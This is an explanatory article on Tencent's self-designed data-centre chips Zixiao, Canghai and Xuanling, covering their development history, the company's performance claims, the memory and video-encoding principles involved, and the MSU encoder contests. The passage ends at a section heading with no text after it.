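# Tencent's Zixiao AI chip and its in-house chips Canghai and Xuanling

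## The 2021 announcement and the team behind the chips

Zixiao (紫霄), Canghai (沧海) and Xuanling (玄灵) are three data-centre chips that Tencent designed for its own servers. Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat, also runs a very large video-game business and one of China's main public clouds. Zixiao runs AI models, Canghai converts video from one format to another, and Xuanling takes over network and storage work from a cloud server's main processor. Tencent presented all three on 3 November 2021, the first time it had publicly discussed its progress in chip development, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent launches three self-designed chips in expansion drive*.

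Tencent made the announcement at its annual Digital Ecosystem Summit, which China Daily's *Tencent digital ecosystem summit held at OVC* (2021) places in Wuhan's East Lake high-tech zone on 3 and 4 November. Tang Daosheng (Dowson Tong), who runs Tencent's cloud and smart industries group, said the company had long-term plans for chips and had made real progress in three areas. Qiu Yuepeng, the group's chief operating officer and the president of Tencent Cloud, said that Zixiao performed 100% better than "the industry", Canghai compressed video at least 30% better, and Xuanling offered a fourfold improvement in performance. The same figures appear in 环球网's *腾讯披露芯片研发进展* (2021) and in 苏 (2021), *腾讯邱跃鹏:低码开发是全真互联时代的关键工具*. Neither account names a competing product or a test behind any of the figures, so they are hard to treat as more than a statement of ambition.

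### Designing a chip and making one

Tencent announced Zixiao as a chip for inference, the stage at which a trained AI model receives new inputs and returns answers, such as whether a photo contains banned content. In the earlier stage, training, a developer runs the model over large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers are good enough. A company trains a model once or occasionally, but needs computing power for inference every time somebody uses it.

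A general-purpose processor, or CPU, can do the arithmetic for inference, but much of its circuitry is there to let it run any kind of program. An accelerator is a chip that does one kind of computation faster or more cheaply than a CPU. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators for AI, and each of the three Tencent chips accelerates a different kind of work.

Most accelerators have fixed circuits. The exception that matters for Tencent's history is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which Tencent Cloud describes as an integrated circuit that users can program and reprogram after manufacture. The same FPGA can recognise images one month and process gene sequences the next. Because FPGAs are flexible but slower than a good fixed chip and cost more per unit of work, companies often use them before they commit to a fixed design.

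To design a fixed chip, engineers choose the architecture, describe the circuits in code, simulate them to find mistakes, and work out where every transistor and wire will go. Tape-out is when they send the finished design files to a factory for the first production run. The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. When the first samples come back, the engineers test them. If they find a serious mistake, they may have to correct the design and pay for another run.

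Tencent disclosed little about how far along its chips were. Qiu said that Zixiao had taped out successfully and powered on, which implies that working samples existed. A chip that powers on has passed an important early test, but it may still be too slow, or too hard to produce in quantity, to be worth deploying. 环球网 and 苏 do not report that Canghai or Xuanling had taped out or powered on. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Unveils Three Computer Chips of Its Own Design* (2021), Tencent displayed no prototypes and gave no details of manufacturing methods, and a spokesperson would not comment on where the chips would be made. A Bloomberg report in TechCentral said it was unclear whether Tencent had put any of the chips to use.

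"Self-designed" can also refer to very different amounts of in-house work. Caixin Global pointed out that many technology companies that say they make their own chips work with an outside designer and adapt that firm's product. Most of those that design nearly from scratch still license their basic architecture from the British firm Arm. Tencent did not explain how much of each chip was its own work.

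### Why an internet company would design chips

Tang mainly cited cost. He told Caixin that many Tencent services, including search, rely on AI algorithms, so its own AI chip would help the company manage its spending on them. For the video chip, he pointed to rising demand from health care, online education and livestreaming.

The underlying arithmetic is fairly simple. Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the company then orders a thousand or a million of them. Buying someone else's chip avoids that upfront cost, but the price of each one includes the seller's profit and perhaps circuitry that the buyer never uses. Let F be the one-off cost of the design, c the cost of manufacturing one chip, and p the price of a bought chip that does the same work. The company recovers its design cost after N chips, where

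N = F / (p − c)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chip costs 700 million yuan to design and 10,000 yuan per unit to make, while an equivalent accelerator sells for 45,000 yuan. Each in-house chip then saves 35,000 yuan, so the company breaks even at 20,000 chips. Compared with buying, it would lose 525 million yuan if it needed only 5,000 chips and save 2.8 billion yuan if it needed 100,000.

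The result depends heavily on how good the in-house chip is. Suppose it does only half the work of the bought one, so that two must replace each purchase. The saving per replaced accelerator drops to 25,000 yuan, and break-even rises to 28,000 replaced accelerators, or 56,000 in-house chips. (The example ignores electricity, server space and the engineers who adapt software to the new chip. All of these would probably make a weak in-house chip look worse.)

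Tencent's best argument that this calculation works in its favor is the size of its own traffic. In 2019 its engineers described billions of image-recognition tasks a day, each needing billions of operations. Outside cloud customers could add to the volume, though less than they could for its main rival, Alibaba. Caixin quoted figures from the market researcher IDC that put Tencent's share of the Chinese market for cloud infrastructure and platforms at 11.2% in the first half of 2021, against 37.9% for Alibaba. Alibaba had also started earlier, releasing an AI inference chip, the Hanguang 800, in 2019 and a server CPU in October 2021.

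Caixin Global also writes that in-house chips can be 50% cheaper than those from Intel or Qualcomm. It gives no source for the figure, which appears in a passage about smartphone makers, so it's a poor guide to data-centre chips. The article's more useful point is that inference and transcoding chips generally take less expertise to develop than general-purpose ones, which should keep F down. A Tencent insider told Caixin that the company had no plans to enter the general-purpose segment.

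High volume doesn't justify a custom chip if the work changes before the chip has paid for itself. In 2019, Tencent could be confident that its users would keep sending pictures, but much less confident about which AI models would be sorting them three years later. Its hardware team first tried to solve this problem with FPGAs.

### From FPGAs to the Penglai Lab

Much of what is public about the team's early years comes from *消息称腾讯芯片研发一号位高剑林离职创业* (杨, 2026), a short item on the technology news site DoNews that relays a report from the Chinese trade outlet 半导体行业观察. It credits Gao Jianlin (高剑林), an engineer with a Linux background, with starting a hardware team inside Tencent in 2013. A later commentary, *大厂有芯事，爱恨英伟达* (赵, 2026), gives 2013 as the year Gao joined the company. The two accounts are compatible, but the commentary closely follows the DoNews item's wording in places, so it shouldn't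 count as independent evidence.

The team began with FPGAs. According to 杨, its early projects included recognising sensitive images, converting image formats and speeding up a speech-to-text model. In 2017 Tencent began renting FPGAs to outside customers through its cloud. 杨 calls this China's first FPGA cloud server. In *Design and Performance of a General‑Purpose FPGA CNN Accelerator*, Tencent engineer Wang dates the launch to early that year.

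Gao spoke at a forum on renting FPGAs through the cloud on 28 October 2017, according to *数据中心异构加速及FPGA云化服务(FaaS)技术论坛* (2017), slides by 中国科学院计算技术研究所, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His own slides (高, *展望FaaS云服务*) list him as Tencent's head of FPGA technology and technical head of its FPGA cloud service. He argued that the ordinary way of selling FPGA products was painfully slow because a supplier's engineers carried hardware to the customer, explained it on site and left it behind for testing. In the cloud, customers could choose a ready-made design online and pay by use. In one of his examples, gene sequencing, an FPGA server cut one stage of the analysis from 16 hours to 7 and another from 28 hours to 14, compared with a server that had only an Intel CPU.

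Development time was the obstacle for AI. Wang explains that building an FPGA accelerator for a single model could take months, by which time the model's developers might have moved on to another one. The team therefore put a general set of circuits on the FPGA and wrote a compiler, which translates each new model into instructions for those circuits. Switching models then required new instructions instead of new hardware, and took one or two weeks. Wang reports that the time per image on a standard image-recognition model fell from 250 milliseconds on a server with two six-core CPUs to 4 milliseconds on the FPGA, with a 90% lower total cost of ownership. These are Tencent's own measurements, and the comparison used modest CPUs.

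Yu, Wang and colleagues, including Gao, gave a fuller description in *A Data-Center FPGA Acceleration Platform for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Convolutional networks were then the usual models for images. Their main operation, convolution, slides a small grid of numbers across a picture, multiplying and adding at every position. Yu and colleagues found that convolutions made up only 19% of the operation types in Tencent's models but more than 95% of the computation. The engineers therefore gave most of the FPGA to a large array of multiply-and-add units and handled the remaining operation types with a smaller, adjustable unit. The design reached up to 4.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

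They compared it with Nvidia's P4, a GPU for data centres. In the test set up for quick answers, the FPGA was between 1.4 and 3.9 times as fast, depending on the model. In the test set up for total output, it reached 89% of the GPU's throughput and returned each answer in one fifty-seventh of the time. That is respectable for an FPGA almost two years older than the P4, with a fifth of its memory bandwidth. It also suggests why the team might have wanted its own chip. A programmable part from 2014 had nearly matched a purpose-built GPU, so a fixed circuit on newer manufacturing technology could plausibly do much better. At the 2017 forum, a Baidu architect, 漆 (2017), in *FPGA在数据中心和云服务的探索与实践*, called FPGAs a necessary step on the way to AI chips.

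Tencent began moving to fixed chips of its own the following year. 杨 and 赵 both date the start of AI chip design to 2018, so it was already under way when the team published its FPGA results in 2019. Both also date the first chip to 2020, the year Tencent set up its chip team, the Penglai Lab (蓬莱实验室). The lab's founding year is the best-supported date in this history, because Caixin Global and 环球网 had already reported it in 2021. According to 环球网, the lab handles chip design and verification from end to end. According to 杨, Gao directly led the groups for architecture, circuit design, verification and physical layout ("back end"), as well as a group working on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions that has no licence fee.

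The date of the first chip is less clear. 杨 first lists it before the founding of the lab, then says the team received its first AI chip back from the factory after the founding. That chip had a "TPU architecture", a reference to Google's tensor processing units, which are also built around a large array of multiply-and-add circuits. Tencent used it for image recognition in its cloud, where it replaced Nvidia products. But Bloomberg's 2021 report called the three newly announced chips Tencent's first and described the effort as a year old. Perhaps the 2020 chip was an early Zixiao that Tencent kept quiet about for a year, or a predecessor that never got a public name. Bloomberg may have counted from the founding of the lab, which would explain the "year" but not why the report leaves out the earlier chip.

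### Gao Jianlin's departure

Tang and Qiu were the public faces of the 2021 announcement, and neither Caixin nor 环球网 mentioned Gao. On 21 August 2026, 杨 relayed the trade outlet's report that Gao had recently left Tencent to found a chip company. The company would design high-performance RISC-V CPUs for AI servers and agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). The report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter for its account of Gao's research at Tencent, and it includes no comment from Tencent or Gao. Neither is known to have publicly confirmed the report.

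The best evidence that Gao left Tencent is a company registration. 赵 says the new company, 恒一纪元 (Hengyi Jiyuan), was registered in April 2026 and completed a change to its registration at the end of July, with Gao as its legal representative. This can be checked and makes his departure quite likely, though it doesn't establish when he left or on what terms. 赵 also notes that Gao did not appear in any public coverage of the July conference where Tencent presented the newest Zixiao.

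赵 argues that the departure doesn't mean Tencent is retreating from chip design, since its spending on the work was at a peak when Gao left. 赵 instead attributes the departure to volume. Every cloud company needs similar CPUs, but a CPU designed inside Tencent would serve only Tencent, while an independent company can sell the same design to all of them. Lu Shan (卢山) set a precedent when he left ByteDance's server-chip business in 2023 to found a RISC-V company, and Tencent Cloud is now one of his customers. The argument fits what the insider told Caixin in 2021 about general-purpose chips. It fits less well with 杨's report that Gao's work at Tencent had come to include CPUs, which suggests that the company's interests had widened since then. Gao has given no public reason for leaving, so this explanation remains 赵's interpretation.

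## How Zixiao works, what Tencent claims for it and where it runs

Tencent designed Zixiao for the kind of work its engineers had first run on FPGAs. 环球网 lists the intended uses as image and video processing, natural language, and search and recommendation. It also lists the main parts: AI cores, HBM2e memory joined to them by 2.5D packaging, a computer-vision accelerator, and an accelerator that encodes and decodes video. Tencent has not published a diagram of how these parts connect, so the route described below is the usual one for a chip that has them.

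### From a video file to an answer

Suppose Tencent wants to check a user's uploaded video for banned content. A compressed video stores some frames in full and mostly records the changes between them. An image model can't normally work on the compressed data directly, so the decoder first rebuilds complete frames.

Putting the decoder on the chip greatly reduces the data the server's CPU has to send it. An uncompressed frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 6.2 megabytes, so video at 30 frames per second comes to 187 megabytes per second. The compressed stream might need only half a megabyte per second. For a hundred such streams, the CPU would send the chip about 50 megabytes per second, instead of the almost 19 gigabytes per second it would have to send if it decoded them itself.

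The computer-vision accelerator probably takes over next. Tencent has not said which operations it performs, but image models usually expect a small picture of a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels. Some part of the system has to shrink and crop each frame and adjust its colours. These are simple calculations on a great many pixels, which a small fixed circuit can do cheaply. The resulting picture is about 150 kilobytes, one forty-first of the original frame. (A text request would skip both of these stages.)

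Tencent Architect's *Inside Tencent's Breakthrough AI, Video, and Network Chips*, a repost of an engineering account, explains that Tencent added the two accelerators to overcome performance bottlenecks. In a hypothetical example, if a CPU can prepare 1,000 frames per second and the AI cores can process 3,000, the cores spend two-thirds of their time waiting, and faster cores wouldn't increase the number of frames processed.

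The AI cores then run the model, multiplying the pixel values by the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), adding up the results and passing them to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each category. If the score for banned content is too high, Tencent's software can block the video or send it to a human reviewer.

### HBM2e and the limits of memory speed

Most models have too many weights to fit inside the processor, so the processor has to read them from separate memory chips. HBM2e is an improved version of second-generation high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and run wires vertically through the stack. Each stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary server memory module.

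An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires into so small a space. In 2.5D packaging, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin shared base, usually silicon, with much denser wiring. In 3D packaging, the memory would sit on top of the processor. The short connections in both designs also reduce the energy needed to move each bit.

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. It sets a lower limit on how long inference takes:

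minimum time = bytes read ÷ bandwidth

Enflame (燧原科技), a Shanghai AI chip company in which Tencent is a large shareholder, compares HBM2e figures for several products from companies other than Tencent in its *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Nvidia's A100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM2e and a bandwidth of 2.0 terabytes per second, while AMD's MI250X has 128 gigabytes and 3.2 terabytes per second.

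Consider a language model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, running on the A100. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read essentially all 14 gigabytes of weights for each one:

14 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 7 milliseconds

One user therefore gets at most about 143 tokens per second, however fast the cores are. The roughly 14 billion operations needed for each token would take only 0.045 milliseconds at the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, since a single read of the weights can serve all of them. On these numbers, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 156 simultaneous requests, ignoring the extra memory that each conversation needs.

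Image models behave differently. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, has about 51 megabytes of weights at the same precision and needs about 8 billion operations per picture. On the A100, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would each take about 0.026 milliseconds, so arithmetic becomes the limit with as few as two pictures at a time. (Real systems also have to move intermediate results around.)

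Zixiao's bandwidth and memory capacity are not public. The MI250X has 60% more bandwidth than the A100 even though both use the same generation of memory, so knowing that Zixiao uses HBM2e isn't enough to work out its bandwidth.

Zixiao's memory is a bit surprising for a 2021 chip that would spend much of its time on images. Enflame writes that inference cards for models of up to about 10 billion weights usually have cheaper conventional memory or low-end HBM. Its own third-generation chip, which powers an inference card that Tencent uses on a large scale, has GDDR6 graphics memory. Tencent has not explained its choice, but recommendation models may be part of the reason, because they look up entries in very large tables and do fairly little arithmetic on each.

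Fast memory became more valuable once language models spread. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards operations that do less arithmetic on each byte and so need high memory bandwidth. But bandwidth alone wouldn't have made Zixiao a good chip for large language models. Enflame's second-generation chips, designed for older kinds of models, also had high-speed memory. Enflame says software could make large models run on them, but not at the speed customers needed. At the end of 2023 it wrote down about 126 million yuan of second-generation inventory that had no orders. Tencent had designed the original Zixiao for the same older market, so the chip may well have become outdated in a similar way.

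### The performance claims of 2021 and 2023

Reports differ on what Tencent compared Zixiao with when it claimed in November 2021 that the chip performed 100% better. Qiu compared it with "the industry". Tencent Architect refers to "industry benchmarks", which might mean standard tests but is more likely a loose translation of the same phrase. Tyson writes in *China's Tencent unveils its first homegrown data centre processors* that Zixiao is twice as fast as a rival chip Tencent had used before. Shilov writes in *Tencent Developing Three SoCs Set to Replace Western Processors* that it is 100% better than competing products, but adds that the executive did not elaborate. He also says the chip was in "trial production".

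How impressive it is to double a card's speed depends on the card. In 2019, Tencent's engineers had compared their FPGA with Nvidia's P4, which dated from 2016. Doubling the P4's speed five years after its release would have been unremarkable, but a chip twice as fast as the A100, then a year old, would have been among the fastest AI chips in the world. Tencent would presumably have named the A100 if Zixiao had been twice as fast.

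Tencent Cloud made two new claims about Zixiao in April 2023, in a statement mainly about Canghai. It said the chip offered up to 3 times the computing performance and cut overall costs by more than 45%, according to 阿思達克's *騰訊雲:自研視頻編解碼芯片「滄海」已量產並投用數萬片* (2023). Tencent credited its own acceleration modules and a 存算 architecture, a term that combines the words for storage and computing. It could mean either that calculation happens inside the memory or that memory is arranged around the cores. The hardware announced in 2021 fits the second meaning better.

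One can check whether the 2023 figures are compatible. Suppose both refer to the same older chip and the same work, and let S be the speed-up and r the fraction of cost saved. A Zixiao chip replaces S older chips, so the amount it can cost to own and run, relative to one of them, is

S × (1 − r) = 3 × 0.55 = 1.65

Each Zixiao could therefore cost 65% more than the chip it replaced and still deliver the claimed saving. That is plausible for a chip with expensive memory and packaging. However, 3 is the top of Tencent's range for speed, while 45% is the bottom of its range for savings. If the average speed-up was only 2, each Zixiao could cost 10% more. If the two chips cost the same, an average speed-up of 1.82 would be enough to save 45%. The claims are consistent with each other, but they aren't enough to work out Zixiao's price or typical speed.

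They also leave out most of what a buyer would want to know:

- **The rival chip and the workload.** The choice of test matters a great deal. From its 2019 results, Tencent could have described the same FPGA as slightly worse than the P4 or vastly better.
- **Precision.** Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes to read, and many chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. If Tencent ran Zixiao at 8 bits and the rival at 16, that alone could account for the whole 100%.
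- **Power.** The A100 draws up to 400 watts. Zixiao's consumption is unknown, though electricity and cooling should be part of any "overall cost".

It's also unclear whether the 2021 and 2023 claims are about the same hardware. The increase from 2 times to 3 times could have come from better software, an easier comparison, or a newer chip under the same name.

Independent surveys can't fill the gap. The table by Reuther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists more than a hundred AI accelerators, including Alibaba's Hanguang 800, two Baidu chips and an Enflame card, but nothing from Tencent. The survey collects commercial products with published peak performance and power figures. Zixiao would be missing if Tencent never released those figures, so its absence isn't evidence that the chip is slow.

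### Where Zixiao runs

Tencent's clearest statement about Zixiao's deployment is also from April 2023, when it said that its internal businesses were already using the chip. It did not name a service or say how many chips were in use. In the same statement, it said that it had deployed tens of thousands of Canghai chips and that outside cloud customers were using them. If Zixiao had reached a similar scale, Tencent would probably have said so.

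According to 杨, after the "TPU-architecture" chip that replaced Nvidia products in image recognition, the team developed further AI chips in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and Tencent deployed them in batches in its data centres. 杨 never uses the name Zixiao. The 2022 or 2023 chip could be the one in Tencent's statement, since the company had working samples in late 2021 and reported internal use 17 months later. But Tencent may have developed chips it never named publicly.

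In *腾讯表态拥抱更多芯片厂商，跻身大厂供应链有多难？* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报 reported on 6 June that Tencent had last launched an AI inference chip in 2021, and that this chip was mainly for older uses such as search recommendation instead of large language models. This account and 杨's can both be right if Tencent put its later chips into service without announcing them. DIGITIMES's *科技1分鐘：騰訊自研「紫霄」晶片，為何較少被提起？* (2026) likewise describes Zixiao as having a lower profile than the chips of Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba.

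Zixiao doesn't seem to have had much of a role in Tencent's early work on large models. In September 2024, Tencent vice-president 司 (2024) described the technology behind Hunyuan, the company's main family of AI models, in *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*. He discussed Tencent's own training software, its own network for connecting up to 128,000 GPUs, and a way to get more out of low-end GPUs by combining their memory with the server's. He didn't mention an in-house AI chip, though an article about Tencent's independent innovation would have been a natural place to mention one that was important to Hunyuan.

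### Zixiao 2.0

赵 makes much more ambitious claims in the September 2026 commentary that also discussed Gao's departure. According to 赵, Tencent and Enflame jointly developed Zixiao 2.0 for training and inference, and Tencent presented it in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. 赵 says it trains models 4 times as fast as the previous generation and has 3 times the inference throughput. (Read strictly, the Chinese wording means 5 and 4 times, but writers often use it loosely.) 赵 adds that Tencent's own businesses were the first to deploy the chip, that it improved performance in Hunyuan training by 50%, and that a Zixiao 3.0 is coming.

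赵 attributes the two speed figures to official data that Tencent released during WAIC. Tencent's own English-language release on the conference (2026) covers models for robots, a platform for building AI agents and an office assistant, but no chip. According to 第一财经's *腾讯云：将大规模部署国产化算力和NPO超级节点* (2026), a Tencent Cloud executive promised at a WAIC forum to deploy Chinese-made computing on a large scale to cut inference costs, and planned large groups of tightly connected accelerators for the fourth quarter. The item doesn't mention Zixiao. Leitech (2026) opens its account of the exhibition with a list of computing hardware from Huawei, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and several others, but not Tencent.

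A presentation at a smaller session is still possible, but 赵's account is the only source for the name, the speed figures and the launch.

Enflame reported in its April filing that it and a customer had used its fourth-generation cards to pre-train small and medium-sized Hunyuan models, so its hardware was already training Tencent's models before WAIC. Enflame said it was also working with customers to connect tens of thousands of cards, but that foreign chips still dominated training for models with a trillion weights. The filing's chapters on Enflame's products and core technology do not mention Zixiao or a chip designed jointly with Tencent.

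赵's commentary is not entirely consistent about the relationship either. It first calls Zixiao 2.0 a joint product, then describes Zixiao and Enflame's chips as two parallel tracks, one in-house and one from a company Tencent has invested in. Zixiao 2.0 might be a separate design that borrows Enflame's technology, or it might be closely related to Enflame's fourth-generation chip, which also handles both training and inference. If the two chips are closely related, "in-house" would be a generous description, and some cards could be counted by both companies.

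The comparison with the "previous generation" is also odd, because Tencent announced the 2021 Zixiao as an inference chip and never published a training speed for it. The baseline for a fourfold gain in training must therefore be either a different chip, perhaps one of the unnamed ones in 杨's account, or a training test on hardware that Tencent hadn't built for training.

The 50% gain in Hunyuan training may have yet another baseline, since 赵 doesn't say what hardware Tencent had used before. If the baseline was the same, the figures can still fit together. Let f be the share of the original training time that the chip speeds up fourfold while the rest stays unchanged. The overall speed-up is 1.5 when

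1 ÷ (1 − f + f/4) = 1.5

which gives f ≈ 0.44. The remaining 56% might be communication between chips, loading data or work that still ran on other hardware. That is possible, but a team that had control over the whole system would hope to do better.

赵 also reports that Tencent planned for Zixiao to make up 30% of its additions in 2026, and for its in-house chip deployment to reach on the order of 100,000 cards by the end of that year. 赵 doesn't specify what the 30% is a share of. If it means accelerators, and all 100,000 cards were new in 2026, Tencent would be adding about 333,000 accelerators in total, or fewer if some of the in-house cards were already running.

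Tencent's target of 100,000 Zixiao cards in use would be a large deployment by the standards of Chinese AI chips. 南方都市报 cites estimates from the market researcher IDC that Huawei shipped 812,000 cards in 2025, T-Head 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon about 116,000 each. Enflame sold 66,000. These are annual figures, while Tencent's target is for the total in use, but 100,000 cards would still make Zixiao a significant product, whereas DIGITIMES described it as obscure in June.

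Tang Daosheng sounded less ambitious when 南方都市报 and other outlets interviewed him on 5 June. He said that designing chips in-house would not solve the shortage of production capacity, and that Tencent's strategy was to work with more chip companies. This doesn't contradict the plan 赵 describes, since Tencent could do both. Still, his remarks are strange a month before the launch of a new in-house chip, in the middle of a year when such chips were supposed to supply 30% of additions.

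Tencent has not published a count of Zixiao cards, and it was still short of computing power at the start of December. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯被曝削减亏损业务 为明年采购芯片和扩充算力腾资源* (2026) puts Tencent's capital spending for the first three quarters at 166 billion yuan, up 179% from a year earlier. But the company's president, Liu Chiping (Martin Lau), said that supply limited how much computing power Tencent could rent or build, and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer as a result. The report, which draws on an investigation by 21世纪经济报道, says Alibaba and ByteDance are responding to the shortage partly with in-house chips. For Tencent, it mentions long-term computing contracts and a reported plan to cut loss-making businesses to free up money for chips, but not Zixiao.

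## Canghai for video and Xuanling for cloud networking

Canghai is much better documented than Zixiao because Moscow State University (MSU) has repeatedly tested Tencent's video encoders against competing products. The chip transcodes video, meaning it decodes a video and re-encodes it in another format, resolution or bitrate (bits per second). For example, if a streamer broadcasts in 1080p, the platform may also need 720p and 480p versions for viewers with slower connections.

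A video standard such as H.264, H.265 or the newer H.266 specifies how a decoder turns bits back into pictures. It leaves the choice of those bits to the encoder, which can describe the same picture in a huge number of valid ways. Two encoders for the same standard can therefore produce files of very different sizes.

### How an encoder saves bits

After the decoder rebuilds the complete frames, the encoder divides each one into blocks and searches earlier frames for similar patches. If a ball has moved 12 pixels to the right, the encoder can store that shift and a small correction instead of the ball itself. Comparing a 16 × 16 block with every position up to 64 pixels away in each direction takes about 4.3 million pixel comparisons. A 1080p frame contains about 8,100 such blocks, so an exhaustive search at 60 frames per second would take about 2 trillion comparisons per second. Real encoders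 reduce this work by skipping most positions, so they sometimes miss the best match.

The encoder then has several candidate descriptions of each block and picks the one that minimises

D + λR

D is the distortion, often the sum of the squared pixel errors after decoding. R is the number of bits, and λ sets how much extra distortion the encoder will accept to save one bit. Suppose copying a patch unchanged takes 20 bits and leaves a distortion of 500, while adding a correction takes 80 bits and leaves 200. At λ = 3 the scores are 560 and 440, so the encoder adds the correction. At λ = 8 they are 660 and 840, so it copies the patch unchanged.

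The encoder discards most of the detail during quantisation. It converts the correction into a set of frequencies, divides each value by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 10, the value 87 becomes 9, which the decoder turns back into 90. With a step of 40, it becomes 2, which the decoder turns back into 80. Larger steps also round many small values to zero, which takes up almost no space.

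Rate control adjusts the step size, and usually λ with it, as the video goes on. If an explosion uses too many bits, the encoder has to compress the next frames more heavily to stay within the viewer's connection speed.

### What Canghai does in hardware

According to 环球网, Canghai has circuits for high-precision motion search, "full" rate-distortion optimisation and adaptive quantisation. "High-precision" probably means that the search can detect shifts of a fraction of a pixel, which H.265 allows. "Full" optimisation normally means that the encoder calculates the actual bit count and distortion of each candidate instead of using faster estimates. Adaptive quantisation uses larger steps where viewers are less likely to notice the loss. Tencent took the rate-control methods from its cloud software encoder.

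环球网 also mentions a scalable multi-core layout, an encoding pipeline and layered memory, but does not describe them in detail. In a typical pipeline, one circuit searches for motion in a block while the next quantises the previous block, so no stage has to wait for the whole frame. Several cores can work on different videos or on different parts of one frame.

Layered memory usually means small, fast memories next to the circuits, backed by larger, slower ones. It matters most for motion search. In the example above, the search area is 144 × 144 pixels, and most of it overlaps with the search area for the neighbouring block. A chip that keeps the overlap in local memory only has to fetch a strip 16 pixels wide, one-ninth of the data.

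Tencent said in April 2023 that Canghai takes 4 milliseconds to encode a 1080p frame, and that its throughput hardly depends on the settings or the type of video, according to 阿思達克. At that speed, encoding one frame at a time, the chip could handle 250 frames per second, more than twice the rate needed for 120 fps video.

This makes another of Tencent's figures a bit puzzling. Pandaily's *Tencent’s Self-Developed Chip Canghai Enters Mass Production* puts the capacity of one machine at 1,024 channels. If each channel were 1080p at 30 fps, the machine would have to encode 30,720 frames per second, which would take about 123 chips at 250 frames per second each. More likely, each chip encodes several frames at once, the channels have a lower resolution, or both.

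### The MSU contests

Tencent's first win was in MSU's *Hardware Video Codecs Express Comparison 2020*. Its encoder, YaoChiV500, faced seven others: Nvidia's H.264 and H.265 encoders on a Titan RTX graphics card, Intel's two equivalents, NGCodec's H.265 encoder on an Amazon cloud FPGA, and the software encoders x264 and x265. All had to process at least 60 frames per second. MSU used 50 full-HD videos for the calculated measures and showed 10 to human viewers, and Tencent's encoder did best in both tests.

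The calculated measures were:

- **PSNR**, which converts the average squared pixel error (MSE) into decibels: 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE) for ordinary 8-bit video. Cutting the error to a tenth adds 10 decibels.
- **SSIM**, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas, because viewers notice damaged structure more than a slight change in brightness.
- **VMAF**, a Netflix formula that combines several measures to predict how viewers would rate the picture.

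Tencent cited this win when it announced Canghai in 2021, but MSU had tested an FPGA board. The finished chip first powered on in March 2022, according to Tencent Tech's *Tencent's Canghai V2 Chip Enters Mass Production* (2026). Tencent therefore had no working chip when it first claimed at least 30% better compression, and presumably based the figure on the FPGA version or on simulation.

The chip itself took part in the next hardware contest that Tencent advertised, whose results MSU (2023) published on 14 April. There were 14 encoders and 53 full-HD videos, with separate rankings for 60, 120 and 240 fps. Canghai entered the first two, and MSU ranked each on four measures: PSNR, SSIM, and VMAF with and without colour. Tencent's claim of eight first places is correct, but three of them were shared, since MSU treats scores within about 1% of each other as a tie. At 60 fps, Canghai tied on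 PSNR and SSIM with Streamlake-200, a chip from the short-video company Kuaishou, and on VMAF with colour it tied with ByteDance's FPGA encoder. It appears to have won all four measures at 120 fps outright. (MSU's results also print "1st" beside the encoders listed below it, but they name Canghai alone as the best fixed chip at that speed.)

Nvidia's entry was again the Titan RTX, which dates from 2018. According to *Evaluation of Hardware-based Video Encoders on Modern GPUs for UHD Live-Streaming* (2025), Nvidia introduced hardware encoding for AV1, a newer standard, in late 2022. The contest is good evidence that Canghai was among the best hardware encoders of its time, but weaker evidence that it beat the best Nvidia product on sale in April 2023.

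The contests also can't confirm Tencent's claims about speed and cost. MSU wrote in its later reports that it examined only picture quality, although latency, power use and the number of streams per machine may be critical for businesses.

### What better compression is worth

Tencent said in April 2023 that Canghai's compression was over 35% better than that of standard products on the market, and that at 120 fps it needed over 10% fewer bits than the industry's leading level for the same quality. Tencent did not name the products in either comparison, but the two figures are compatible if the "standard products" were well behind the leaders.

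"35% better" is also ambiguous. It could mean 35% fewer bits, or a compression ratio 1.35 times as high, which would save only 26%.

Suppose a million people watch a live stream that a standard encoder would send at 4 megabits per second. (MSU's 2022 tests of full-HD H.265 used target bitrates from 0.7 to 10 megabits per second.) With 35% fewer bits, each viewer would receive 2.6 megabits per second, and the platform would send 630 terabytes less every hour. On the weaker reading, it would send about 467 terabytes less. At a hypothetical price of 0.1 yuan per gigabyte, the platform would save 63,000 or 46,700 yuan an hour.

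The same calculation for 100 viewers gives at most 6.3 yuan an hour, while the encoding work stays the same. A software encoder that compressed as well but kept several CPU cores busy could easily cost more than it saved. This is probably why Pandaily singles out live streams with fewer than 200 viewers as a good use for Canghai, since a cheap encoder matters more there than saved bandwidth.

Tencent Cloud Developer's *Tencent Canghai V2 Hardware Encoder Wins 12 First‑Place Awards at MSU Competition* credits the first Canghai with saving billions of yuan in storage and bandwidth. Under the assumptions above, saving one billion yuan on bandwidth alone would take about 16 billion hours of viewing. That's conceivable for a company with more than a billion users, but Tencent hasn't shown how it calculated the savings.

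### Deployment and Canghai V2

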